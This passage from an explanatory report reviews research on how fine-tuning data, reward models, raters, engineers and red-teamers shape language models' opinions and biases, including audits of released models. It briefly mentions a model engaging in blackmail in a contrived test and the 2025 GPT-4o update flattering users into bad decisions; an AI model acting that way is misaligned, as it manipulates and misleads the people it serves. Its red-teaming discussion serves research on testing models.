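Before developers train a model on comparisons, they train the base model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters through both stages. At regular intervals, they asked each model 550 questions on 11 contentious topics and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

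The models' positions changed early in supervised fine-tuning, and the direction depended on the examples. When a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the neutral share of its answers about immigration rose by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. When the same model trained on Alpaca, a set of computer-generated instructions and answers, the supportive share rose by 15 points and the neutral share hardly changed. These shifts matched the leanings of the data, as about 72 percent of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67 percent of the Alpaca ones were supportive.

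Neither collection was designed to teach a view on immigration. The examples also show how earlier raters could influence a model they never worked on. GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral, cautious answers, and a model that imitates its conversations picks up that tendency, along with any influence the people who trained GPT-3.5 had on its answers.

Bhatia and colleagues found that later training on two popular sets of comparisons changed the models' positions much less. They call the changes minimal, which understates some of their results. Supportive answers about climate change rose by 20 points under PPO, a standard algorithm for RLHF, and by 27 points under SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO. Supportive answers about abortion rose by 5 points under PPO and 11 under SimPO.

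They argue that this happens because the preferred and rejected answers in these collections usually express similar values and differ mainly in length, tone or style. To test this, they generated two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one for and one against some position, and always marked the same side as preferred. DPO raised the share of supportive answers about immigration by 53 points when the preferred answers were supportive. When the preferred answers were opposed, it moved the model only part of the way toward opposition. SimPO produced a shift of 15 points in the supportive case, and PPO produced almost none, though weakening its penalty for moving away from the earlier model allowed more change.

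This limits what a more representative pool of raters can achieve. If both answers to a question about a family quarrel give the same advice in different tones, raters from any background can only train the model's tone. To learn what different groups value, a developer has to show them answers that differ in values, and then use a training method that lets their choices affect the model.

Google DeepMind reported a similar pattern in much larger models. Its researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash trained only to predict text and gave them supervised fine-tuning but none of the later training. On tests of unsafe answers, needless refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks, these versions behaved much like the released models. The researchers had expected otherwise, and they warn that the result may not hold for other companies' models or later versions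 of Gemini.

If that is how Gemini works, the people who write or select its example answers may have more influence over its safety than those who compare answers afterwards. But the tests did not cover most of what raters might teach, such as how to discuss religion or comfort someone. Choosing the examples does not give full control, however. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind found that removing examples that showed an unwanted trait was often surprisingly ineffective at preventing it. These traits included expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test.

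### What a reward model inherits

Reward models also start out as language models, so they have leanings before they see any ratings. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma. The researchers asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and checked how each model scored every possible one-word answer.

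Reward models built on Gemma tended to favour words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", while those built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom". One developer trained both kinds on the same preference data, yet its Gemma version scored variations of "Love" highest and its Llama version scored variations of "Freedom" highest. The same contrast appeared in the underlying language models, including versions trained only to predict text.

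Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models with identical data and settings, changing only the base model. Ali and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the base models and changing the raters. The gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed during training and was smaller with more data, but overcoming it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. The gap between Qwen, a Chinese family of models, and the other two remained even after 100,000. Another team's reward models still showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, although that team's method deliberately preserved parts of the base model.

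Scoring single words is very different from giving advice about a divorce, and the controlled experiments covered only two kinds of value. Still, the experiments show that two companies could hire the same raters and get reward models that favour different things, if the companies started from different base models. A small rating project is especially likely to leave the base model's leanings in place.

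These results do not conflict with those of Bhatia and colleagues, who did not test the effect of pretraining. The base model is the starting point, and training on example answers can quickly move the model far from it. How far comparisons then move the model depends on how many there are, how much the compared answers differ, and the training method.

### Did African annotators teach ChatGPT to "delve"?

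ChatGPT became known for overusing words such as "delve". A popular explanation is that it learned them from raters in countries such as Nigeria, where these words are supposedly more common in formal English. This would require that ChatGPT's raters came from such countries, that the words are more common there, and that the raters preferred answers containing them. OpenAI has not disclosed enough about its raters for outsiders to check where they came from.

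Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, looked into the second. They identified 21 words, including "delve", whose use in medical abstracts had jumped since 2020 and which ChatGPT used more than human authors did. In a collection of texts from different varieties of English, they found no sign that these words were especially common in any one variety. This is only moderate evidence against the Nigerian explanation, because the collection has about a million words for most varieties. A word used three times per million words would appear about three times in each of these, and even if Nigerians used it twice as often, the difference would be hard to tell from chance.

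They also compared two versions of Llama 2, one before and one after its training as an assistant. Abstracts written by ChatGPT were much more predictable to the later version than to the earlier one, and the difference was smaller for abstracts written by humans. This suggests that some part of assistant training encourages the style, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback because the versions also differ in supervised fine-tuning. A first experiment with human raters was inconclusive, partly because participants seemed to have become wary of the word "delve".

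Juzek and Ward made a second attempt in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025). They had the base and assistant versions of a newer Llama model continue the same medical abstracts, and the assistant version used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often. They then created pairs of abstracts of similar length and content, one with many of the words the assistant version overused and one with few. They recruited 400 people from English-speaking countries in the Global South, 90 percent of them in Africa, to choose between the two. After they removed careless participants, 213 people and 4,039 choices remained. These participants preferred the abstract with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time.

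Even a preference this slight could matter. With the penalty weight of 0.1 from the earlier worked example, a model that started with no preference would come to choose the favoured wording about 72 percent of the time. So the experiment makes it plausible that human feedback contributes to the overuse of certain words.

But the experiment does not show that African raters in particular are responsible. It had no comparison group from elsewhere, and Americans might have preferred the same versions by the same margin. Juzek and Ward had also removed every text containing "delve" or any other word from their earlier list, because of the backlash against those words. The claim that Nigerian raters favour "delve" more than other raters do therefore remains untested. Testing it would require Nigerian, American and Filipino raters to judge the same pairs of texts, some with "delve" and some without,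 ideally before reading anything about the words chatbots overuse.

### From small open models to the largest ones

Outside researchers mostly use small open models because they can retrain them cheaply and inspect each stage. These experiments can show that a cause can produce an effect, but the size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to other models. Ali and colleagues, for example, used models that other developers had modified to refuse less. Toxicity may have more room to fall in such models than in a commercial assistant that has already had extensive safety training.

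When Christian and colleagues compared Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of up to 27 billion, the contrast between "freedom" and "love" generally grew with size. So greater size, without further training, doesn't seem to remove the leanings a model gets from pretraining. But the biggest developers can collect far more human feedback than any of these experiments used, which could make their raters better able to override those leanings.

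The other signals in commercial training, such as AI feedback, could outweigh a difference between groups of raters. They could also spread that difference to later models, if a model trained on one group's ratings writes their training examples or judges their answers.

A large developer that knew its raters' backgrounds could measure part of the effect of changing raters without training a new assistant. It could train one reward model on each of two groups' existing comparisons, score the same pairs of answers with both models, and count how often they ranked a pair differently. Two more reward models, each trained on comparisons from a random half of one group, would show how much disagreement to expect by chance.

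## Studies comparing what different engineers and testers find

Engineers' and testers' backgrounds might affect a model, as raters' might. Engineers choose the data and write the code, and testers look for faults. A few studies have compared how different people do these jobs. In an experiment with about 400 engineers, women's algorithms were no less biased than men's, but the two groups tended to make different mistakes. Comparisons of red-teamers suggest that their instructions determine much of what they find.

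### Biased programmers or biased data?

When an algorithm treats men and women differently, people usually blame either the programmers or the data. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested both explanations. About four-fifths of the engineers in the study were taking a university machine learning course, where the task counted as graded homework, and the rest were freelancers. Each engineer wrote an algorithm to predict people's maths scores from the kind of information in a job application, then applied it to 20,000 people outside the training data. The researchers knew these people's real scores from an OECD survey of adult skills. They also gave the algorithms pairs of candidates who differed only in sex and measured how much this changed the prediction.

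The researchers divided the engineers at random into four groups:

1. The control group received training data from an unrepresentative sample.
2. The second group received data from a representative sample.
3. The third group received the unrepresentative data and a short reminder that algorithms can be biased.
4. The fourth group received the same data and reminder, plus a plain-language paper on how to correct for an unrepresentative sample.

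In the experiment's public registration, Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) describe the unrepresentative sample as people who fit stereotypes about who is good at maths. An algorithm trained on such a sample may learn a larger gap between men and women than exists. Within each group, the researchers also randomly varied the accuracy students needed to pass and the extra credit they could earn.

Most of the bias came from the data. Engineers with the representative sample built less biased algorithms, about a third of this benefit coming from the way better data made them work longer and respond more to incentives. The reminder improved accuracy, mainly by making errors less erratic rather than by reducing bias. The technical paper helped engineers who understood it, but most did not follow its advice and built worse algorithms than engineers who got only the reminder.

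The share of the bias attributed to the data depends partly on how unrepresentative the researchers chose to make the sample. With a milder skew, the data would have explained less bias. The engineers also had similar technical training, so the experiment can't show what a much wider range of people would have done.

### Equal bias but different errors

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that women, members of ethnic minorities, or engineers with low scores on a test of implicit bias wrote less biased code. The sample for comparing kinds of engineer is about 400, although the experiment produced 8.2 million predictions, because each engineer scored 20,000 people. About 116 of the engineers (29 percent) were women and about 20 (5 percent) were Black or Latino. The result is therefore reasonable evidence about women but very weak evidence about Black and Latino engineers. The study's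 four-page summary gives no effect sizes, so a modest difference between women and men is still possible.

The groups were about equally biased, but engineers from the same group tended to make the same errors, most clearly among men. If one man's algorithm scored a candidate too high, another man's was likely to as well. Averaging a man's and a woman's predictions therefore improved accuracy more than averaging two men's predictions.

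If two algorithms are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of r, averaging their predictions leaves (1 + r)/2 of the original error variance. If the correlation were 0.8 when both programmers are men and 0.4 when one is a man and the other a woman, averaging would leave 90 percent of the variance in the first case and 70 percent in the second.

This is a good argument for mixed teams, because the benefit came from combining people who made different mistakes. The women in this experiment showed no sign of being better at noticing bias against women, which is a common argument for including them. Averaging can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If two algorithms both score women five points too low, their average will too.

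The finding is easy to misread. The technology news site VentureBeat corrected its report on the study, but the article's web address still includes the claim that white men are the worst at reducing AI bias.

The researchers could assign data at random, but not an engineer's sex or ethnicity, so the men and women may also have differed in experience, earlier courses or favourite software. Most of the engineers were classmates doing the same homework. The researchers took precautions against cheating, but if students still swapped ideas mainly with friends of their own sex, that alone could have made errors more alike among students of the same sex. A developer who wants people who make different errors could compare their past work instead of relying on sex.

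### Attacking and judging one's own group

Women and men may be equally likely to notice a skew in maths scores, but people may recognise insults about their own group more readily than outsiders do. *STAR*, a Google DeepMind study, tested whether members of the insulted group were better at provoking the insults from a model and at recognising them.

In January 2024, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company's model, averaging about 16 turns each. Their instructions specified which rule to make the model break, how aggressively to try, and what kind of use to imitate, such as looking up information. If the rule was about hate speech or discriminatory stereotypes, the instructions also specified a target group defined by race, sex or both. The researchers aimed to assign half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and the rest to other people.

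| What the researchers measured | In-group | Out-group |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings that said the model broke the hate speech rule | 50% | 41% |
| Ratings that said the model broke the stereotypes rule | 44% | 41% |
| Attacks that made the model break the assigned rule | 26% | 29% |
| Attacks that made the model break any rule | 41% | 35% |

Only the difference for hate speech is statistically significant. (The paper gives inconsistent figures for out-group raters on the two rules combined, so the table keeps them separate.) The result fits the pattern in the labelling studies, where groups differ most over text about themselves. The attackers' results show no clear in-group advantage, though a modest one is possible. Perhaps outsiders know the common stereotypes well enough, and success depends more on skill at manipulating a chatbot. Later trials, including *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory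 Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), have also asked people to attack models with prompts about their own group.

In-group raters more often objected when the model referred to their group indirectly or repeated a "positive" stereotype. Out-group raters more often objected when the model didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and were more inclined to excuse answers that contained a disclaimer.

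A higher rate of flagging isn't necessarily more accurate, because nobody has an independent list of which conversations were hateful. If the targeted group has the authority to decide what counts as hateful, out-group raters missed some violations. But if the ratings are only evidence of whether a conversation broke a written rule, in-group raters may have applied the rule too broadly. The researchers also told matched raters that people from a group are the best judges of harm to it, which could have encouraged them to flag more, especially if out-group raters weren't told the same thing.

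### What red-teamers test and what users report

The same researchers compared the topics of four sets of conversations. Three came from red-teaming: their own project, Anthropic's 2022 project and a public contest at DEF CON in August 2023. The fourth came from ordinary users of a company's model, who had flagged conversations in which the model did something undesirable. Software sorted a sample of up to 4,000 conversations from each set into 20 topics, and reviewers then labelled the topics.

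| Topic | Flagged by users | Anthropic red team | DEF CON | *STAR* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 30% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Image analysis and software | 13% | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Refusals and questions about AI training | 11% | 3% | 18% | 1% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 0.4% | 21% | 1% | 1% |
| Passwords and account security | 3% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.3% |
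| Gender bias and racism | 4% | 6% | 3% | 42% |

The largest gap is in advice and recommendations, which made up 954 of the 3,165 conversations that users flagged, but only 20 of 3,767 in Anthropic's set and 16 of 3,883 in DEF CON's.

One can measure the overlap between two sets by taking the smaller of their two shares for each of the 20 topics and adding these up. Two sets with the same mix of topics would overlap by 100 percent. The users' complaints overlap by 30 percent with Anthropic's set, 31 percent with *STAR* and 45 percent with DEF CON. The three red-teaming sets overlap with one another by 34 to 41 percent, so they differ from one another about as much as they differ from the complaints. Red-teamers therefore don't seem to share one set of interests that separates them from the public.

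The table does not measure how many dangerous faults red-teamers missed. Users may flag an answer because it is useless, or because it is a refusal that annoys them but that the developer intended. The *STAR* red-teamers could not upload documents, which could help explain why none of their conversations fell under image analysis and software. The conversations also came from different models, and people who flag answers may not be typical users. But some serious faults arise in ordinary advice. An assistant that flatters people into bad decisions, as the GPT-4o update did in 2025, would do much of its harm in a topic these red-teamers hardly touched.

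### How much the instructions explain

Instructions account for a large part of these differences. *STAR* told many of its red-teamers to target people by race or sex, and 42 percent of the sampled conversations were about gender bias or racism. In Anthropic's project, the figure was 6 percent. Both projects used people living in the United States, and a change in the public's interest in prejudice between 2022 and 2024 would not explain a sevenfold difference.

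Anthropic's instructions were much more open, but they still asked people to make the AI behave badly. Someone trying to do that is probably more likely to ask for help with a burglary than for advice on choosing a school for a shy child. A different group of red-teamers with the same instructions would probably also have left everyday advice untested.

But instructions don't explain every difference. *STAR* reports that Anthropic and DEF CON both gave their red-teamers fairly open instructions, yet the two groups concentrated on different things. Many of Anthropic's red-teamers asked for help with malicious acts, while those at DEF CON, a hacker convention, spent more time on passwords and personal data. The DEF CON group may have brought their professional habits with them, or the contest format may have encouraged this focus.

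Professional training can also shape how testers judge results, even without written instructions. Most of the researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed counted successful attacks, but the two from language processing checked answers against labels fixed in advance. The two groups could therefore read the same conversation and disagree about whether it counted as a discovery.

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, directly tested how instructions affect red-teaming results. After reviewing 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, they took instructions from five real projects and created versions that varied which harms were named and how precisely. A language model then followed each version to attack several other models. Changing the kind of harm in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack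 by a factor of 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model under attack. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of attacks and less often when they included formal definitions of harm, though both results could reflect other differences between the original projects.

Because the attackers in the experiment were AI systems, the size of the effect may differ for people. The main comparison also used a single attacker, so it can't show whether instructions matter more than who follows them. When Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more capable attacker, more attacks succeeded, but the instructions had the same kinds of effect. This suggests a stronger red-teamer does not make up for a badly chosen task.

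STAR's method has another advantage when the developer knows what to look for. Because STAR spread attacks over combinations of race and sex, it could show that the model was more likely to produce hateful or stereotyped text about some groups of non-White women than its results for race and sex separately would predict. With open instructions, too few people might have tried those combinations to reveal the pattern. But letting testers choose their own targets may help them find faults that nobody thought to put in the instructions.

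### Two people rarely find the same faults

People notice different things even when they have the same task and material. Usability researchers call this the evaluator effect. In a 1998 experiment by Niels Ebbe Jacobsen, Morten Hertzum and Bonnie John, four evaluators watched the same recordings of four people using a program. Together they listed 93 problems. Only 20 percent of the problems appeared on all four lists, and 46 percent appeared on just one.

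Hertzum and Jacobsen reviewed 11 studies of this kind in *The Evaluator Effect* (2001). They measured agreement between two evaluators by dividing the number of problems both found by the number at least one found. If two people each report 20 problems and share ten, for example, they agree on ten out of 30, or 33 percent. Average agreement ranged from 5 to 65 percent, and experienced evaluators disagreed too.

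As with raters, a difference between groups of testers means little until researchers know how much people differ within each group. Two women testing a chatbot might report problems that differ as much as those reported by a woman and a man. Cowgill and colleagues could check for this because their study included many engineers of each sex.

The evaluator effect also means that adding almost any second tester is worthwhile. In the formula for detection rates, a tester must both run into a fault and recognise it. Every evaluator saw the same recorded events, so the differences in what they found come from recognition. A developer could therefore catch some additional faults with little extra effort by having several people review each test conversation instead of one.

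Hertzum and Jacobsen blamed the disagreement among testers partly on vague goals and criteria for what counts as a problem. Clearer instructions should make testers agree more, but testers who all follow the same precise definition may all overlook the problems it leaves out.

Personal history seems to explain some of the differences between testers. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing* (2022), Alicia DeVos and colleagues used interviews, diaries and workshops to study how ordinary users look for harmful behaviour in algorithms. Users' experience of social bias and exposure to it strongly influenced where they searched and how they interpreted the results. Discussing the results with others also helped users understand them.

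This may be consistent with the finding that in-group attackers did no better in *STAR*, because that project told attackers which group to target. If experience mainly helps people decide where to look, assigning the target will remove most of the advantage. This explanation is only a plausible guess, because DeVos and colleagues studied how users search, not whether one group finds more faults than another.

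Researchers sometimes depend on users to show them what to investigate. One person Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed became interested in red-teaming after seeing Reddit users share ChatGPT's detailed answers about robbery. Another noticed anonymous members of an online community discussing how to "tame" a humanlike chatbot, and built a dataset from their posts.

### What practitioners say about diverse teams

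People who build AI systems often say that diverse teams catch more bias. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, collected such accounts from 25 professionals at a software company operating in Brazil and Portugal. The professionals worked on four projects, including a sign-language translator and a facial recognition system for a cosmetics company.

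The most useful accounts are specific. One interviewee said a deaf colleague had made the team reconsider how people would interact with its product. Another team revised its data to include people with vitiligo, which causes pale patches on the skin, after finding that standard models represented them poorly. A third interviewee said having people with reduced mobility or visible conditions on the team had led to fairer training data.

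Many of the other statements are about what a team might miss without certain people. They don't show that a mixed team found anything.

The questions also invited favourable answers. Interviewers asked for "an example of when team diversity helped identify a bias" and another of when it helped to reduce one. They then asked whether diversity had helped with each of eight kinds of bias. The interview guide has no question about biases that a diverse team missed or a uniform team caught. De Souza Santos and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees were not anonymous and may have given socially acceptable answers. No interviewee mentioned conflict within a diverse team, although other studies have often found it.

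The data also have a smaller problem. The paper reports less than five hours of recordings, but even 22 live interviews at the stated minimum of 23 minutes each would have taken more than eight hours.

The story of the deaf colleague is still believable and need not contradict the experiment with 400 engineers. A deaf person can often tell immediately when a sign-language translator makes a mistake, while most hearing engineers could not. A woman looking at an unrepresentative table of maths scores has no such advantage, because detecting the skew takes statistical knowledge. Belonging to a group is most likely to help someone find a fault when it is visible in use and outsiders lack the knowledge to see it.

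The accounts also don't show whether the person has to be on the team. Deaf testers might have found the same problem, though perhaps only after the engineers had built the product around a wrong assumption.

### Findings that go nowhere

Finding a fault does little good if the company ignores it. *Organization Matters*, the interview study of red-teaming in China, describes how this happens. Red-teaming often began after engineers had finished building the product, sometimes just before release. A serious finding that late could mean expensive changes and a delay, so managers had a reason not to want one.

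One interviewee described a test of weather forecasting software in which the red team got into the system and paused its sensors. The team's fake disaster reports at first amused managers, who considered using them for publicity. The managers later ordered the attacks to stop, although the defending engineers had no way to fix the flaw. At another company, a manager hinted on the fifth day of testing that the red team should let the defenders win.

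Other companies decided in advance what testers would look for. An outside expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would produce them. At a social media company, four people divided up a list of keywords and discussed only those. A more varied group of testers would have made little difference, because the lists had already limited what they could find.

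The interviews offer some support for bringing in outsiders. One interviewee said that red-teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to look for faults along the same lines and become less creative. Specialists have blind spots too. Psychologists who advised on a therapy chatbot recommended standard questionnaires, but users often found them confusing or irritating when they came from an AI.

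Red-teamers also tended to have little status. In one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Managers at one company gradually gave women the job of reviewing AI-generated pornography because they thought women were less likely to quit. Nothing in the interviews indicates that having women on that team changed what it found or what the company fixed.

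These are the recollections of a few people, mostly from the red team's side, and their managers might have explained the decisions differently. But they suggest a limit to what better recruitment can achieve. Suppose a red team finds 40 percent of a model's faults and the company fixes 30 percent of those, or 12 percent of all the faults. If a more varied team found 80 percent and the company still fixed 30 percent of those, it would fix 24 percent of all the faults. The company could also reach 24 percent by keeping the original team and fixing 60 percent of what it found.

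## Audits of released models: whose opinions and whose safety

Once a company releases a model, outsiders can test it without knowing who worked on it. Most of these audits examine whose opinions the model's answers resemble, or whether it is as safe in other languages as in English, and they have found clear patterns in both. But an audit measures the result of everything that went into a model, so it provides much less evidence about the raters' influence.

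### Turning a survey into a measurement

The usual method borrows questions from opinion polls. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and put them to nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. They worked in four steps:

1. They showed the model a question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave each letter.
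2. They set aside the "refused" option and rescaled the other probabilities to add up to 100 percent.
3. They measured how far these probabilities were from the shares of a group, such as Democrats or widowed people, who had chosen each option.
4. They averaged the result over all the questions.

The distance in the third step is the average number of places that answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. With N options, the similarity score is

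1 − distance / (N − 1)

Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always answers "a fair amount" is one place away and scores 0.67, while a model that always answers "not at all" is three places away and scores 0.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, put 2,556 questions from international surveys to one of Anthropic's models. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The table applies the formula above to their figures, counting everyone who didn't choose the economy as choosing democracy. (The researchers themselves used a different distance.)

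| Country | Share choosing a strong economy | Similarity to the model, which chose it 1.35% of the time | Similarity to a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 0.18 | 0.67 |

The model's answers are closest to those of the United States. But a coin toss matches American opinion much better than the model does, even though the model favors the same option as most Americans. The score measures how well a model reproduces the spread of opinion in a group, so a model loses points when its answers are more one-sided than the group's, as well as when it favors a different option. A model that splits its answers evenly will seem closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, which here is Turkey.

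### What survey answers leave out

Multiple-choice questions force models to take positions they might avoid in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues tested some models that companies had trained not to take sides on contentious issues, but the models chose the "refused" option only 1 or 2 percent of the time. Some base models can't handle the format at all. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) reports that the base version of OLMo, an open model, answered "no" to all 1,222 questions, which would make it seem to oppose both a tax rise and a tax cut.

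An audit's results also depend on how its questions are worded. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports that recent research confirms that tuned models lean left. That research also found that earlier tests exaggerated the lean and that small changes in a question's format can shift the result substantially. Careful auditors therefore ask the same question in many ways. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) put each of 239 policy statements to models in 72 versions, including paraphrases and reversals, and sampled 30 answers to each version.

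Even a consistent survey answer may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) describes research in which models showed little open prejudice when a text named a person's race, but substantial bias when the only clue was the person's use of African American English. The contrast was especially strong in models tuned with human feedback. Tuning may have taught them what to say when a question is obviously about race, and survey questions nearly always make their subject obvious.

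### Before and after tuning

Audits come closest to isolating the effect of human feedback when they compare a base model with its tuned version, because both share the same pretraining text. Santurkar and colleagues made an early comparison like this. The table shows how closely two of OpenAI's models matched the opinions of several groups of Americans.

| Group | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change |
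|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The tuned model matched every group less well than the base model did, but the decline was smaller for liberals and the rich. The base model was about equally close to very conservative and very liberal people, whereas the tuned model was closer to very liberal people by 0.05. On a question with two options, that gap corresponds to a difference of 5 percentage points.

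Part of this change may be greater certainty rather than different opinions. The tuned model typically gave one option a probability above 99 percent, and 99 percent of its answers about President Biden expressed approval, making them far more uniform than those of real Democrats. If 70 percent of liberals and 30 percent of conservatives choose some option, a model that chooses it 55 percent of the time scores 0.85 with liberals and 0.75 with conservatives. If tuning raises the model's figure to 99 percent, the scores become 0.71 and 0.31. The gap grows from 0.10 to 0.40, although the model's most likely answer is the same. RLHF can have this effect whenever engineers set a low penalty for moving away from the earlier model, as in the example of the family quarrel.

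The opinions of OpenAI's tuned models were closest to those of liberal, well-educated and well-off groups. Santurkar and colleagues noticed that these groups resembled the InstructGPT labellers, most of whom were young and had degrees, but they caution that nobody outside OpenAI knows who rated its commercial models. The resemblance is also incomplete, because Muslims were among the groups the tuned models matched less well, even though several of the labellers came from Bangladesh, a mostly Muslim country. Every model, including base models trained without human ratings, was a poor match for the opinions of people over 65, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

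OpenAI built text-davinci-003 on a newer base model than davinci, so the two models in the table are not an exact pair. When AI21 Labs tuned one of its models, the model's similarity to very conservative people fell by only 0.027 and its similarity to very liberal people hardly changed. The effect of tuning therefore seems to depend on how a company does it.

Durmus and colleagues tried different amounts of RLHF on Anthropic's model and were surprised to find no strong effect on which countries' opinions it resembled. With any amount, its opinions were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the OpenAI results, since a model can shift from conservative to liberal American opinions without moving closer to Russian ones. Anthropic's raters were also mostly North Americans, and most of its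 pretraining text was in English. If the text and the raters reflect similar opinions, adding more ratings may change little.

### Is it the humans or the data?

In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared training stages by giving seven pairs of small open models short accounts of disputes between two countries, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asking which country had acted more justifiably. They swapped the order of the countries and also asked the opposite question to check that the answers were consistent.

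After tuning, all three Western models favoured China less, and three of the four Chinese models favoured it more. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most. Its odds were equivalent to siding with China 46 percent of the time before tuning and 95 percent after.

However, Qwen was the only Chinese model that ended up clearly favouring China. Seven coin tosses would also split at least six to one about one time in eight, although a test that accounts for the size of the changes gives a statistically significant result. The base model from the French company Mistral almost never answered A or B, so its score means very little. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings their questions didn't bring out.

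The paper's title claims more than the comparison can support. Tuning includes the raters' judgments, but also the example answers, the written rules, any AI feedback and whatever the company does to comply with the law. The result for Qwen is good evidence that something Alibaba did after pretraining, possibly an instruction from management, made the model favour China.

The results from Ceron and colleagues point in the other direction. They used language models to classify documents from the training data of three open models, and found 1.7 to 2.6 times as many left-leaning as right-leaning documents in the pretraining data. They then compared the balance of opinion in the data with each model's positions on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration and the environment, and found an average correlation of 0.88. For OLMo 3, the only model whose later training data they could examine,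 the correlation was already about 0.92 in the base version, before tuning. The model leaned the same way on every issue after tuning, though the political content of the tuning data was more lopsided, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

These correlations don't show that the data caused the models' positions. The pretraining collections also had nearly the same profile of opinion as one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably have matched a collection it wasn't trained on almost as well as the one it was.

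Both studies could be right. People who write on the internet may lean left on welfare and the environment, so a base model may lean left on those subjects before any tuning, while companies could later add a preference for their own country in a border dispute. Tuning can also make models take sides less often. In *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which used politicians' social media posts, the share of neutral answers rose after tuning from 3 to 22 percent for a Gemma model, from 0 to 11 percent for a Llama model and from 5 to 16 percent for a Qwen model. The paper suggests that developers may be trying to make their models politically neutral. Training for truthfulness may also influence models' politics, since *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* cites evidence that it makes larger models lean further left.

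### Do models reflect their makers' ideology?

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, with plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They chose this over asking for opinions because it is closer to ordinary use. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked how positively the writer seemed to regard the person. They then compared the ratings of figures who stood for different causes.

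Both the model's region of origin and the language of the request affected how favourable its answers were to different public figures. American models answering in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders. Models from the same country also differed. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people associated with equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok in this respect, and Meta's resembled Gemini.

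The method avoids the artificiality of a questionnaire, but because each model graded its own writing, two models might describe a politician in similar terms and rate the description differently. The bigger problem is that the title refers to the creators' ideology, which Buyl and colleagues never measured. They recorded only where the companies were based, and they say they did not try to identify causes. The American companies probably hire from much the same pool of engineers, so the broad background of their staff does not obviously explain the split between Gemini and Claude.

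The Chinese results suggest another explanation. Baidu's model was more favourable to supporters of China and Russia, and Alibaba's to supporters of the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues think this is because Baidu builds mainly for the Chinese market and Alibaba wants to compete internationally. If so, two companies with similar employees could make different models because they want different customers.

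### Twenty-one models with similar values

Models differ little from one another compared with how much people differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Meta and elsewhere surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests to a chatbot and chose among four answers to each. Most sets contained a balanced answer, two answers expressing opposite values, and a default answer from a Llama model.

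The researchers looked at two contrasts from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study: secular versus traditional values, and self-expression versus "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first. For example, if someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, a traditional answer might offer the comfort of faith, while a secular one might say that healing takes time.

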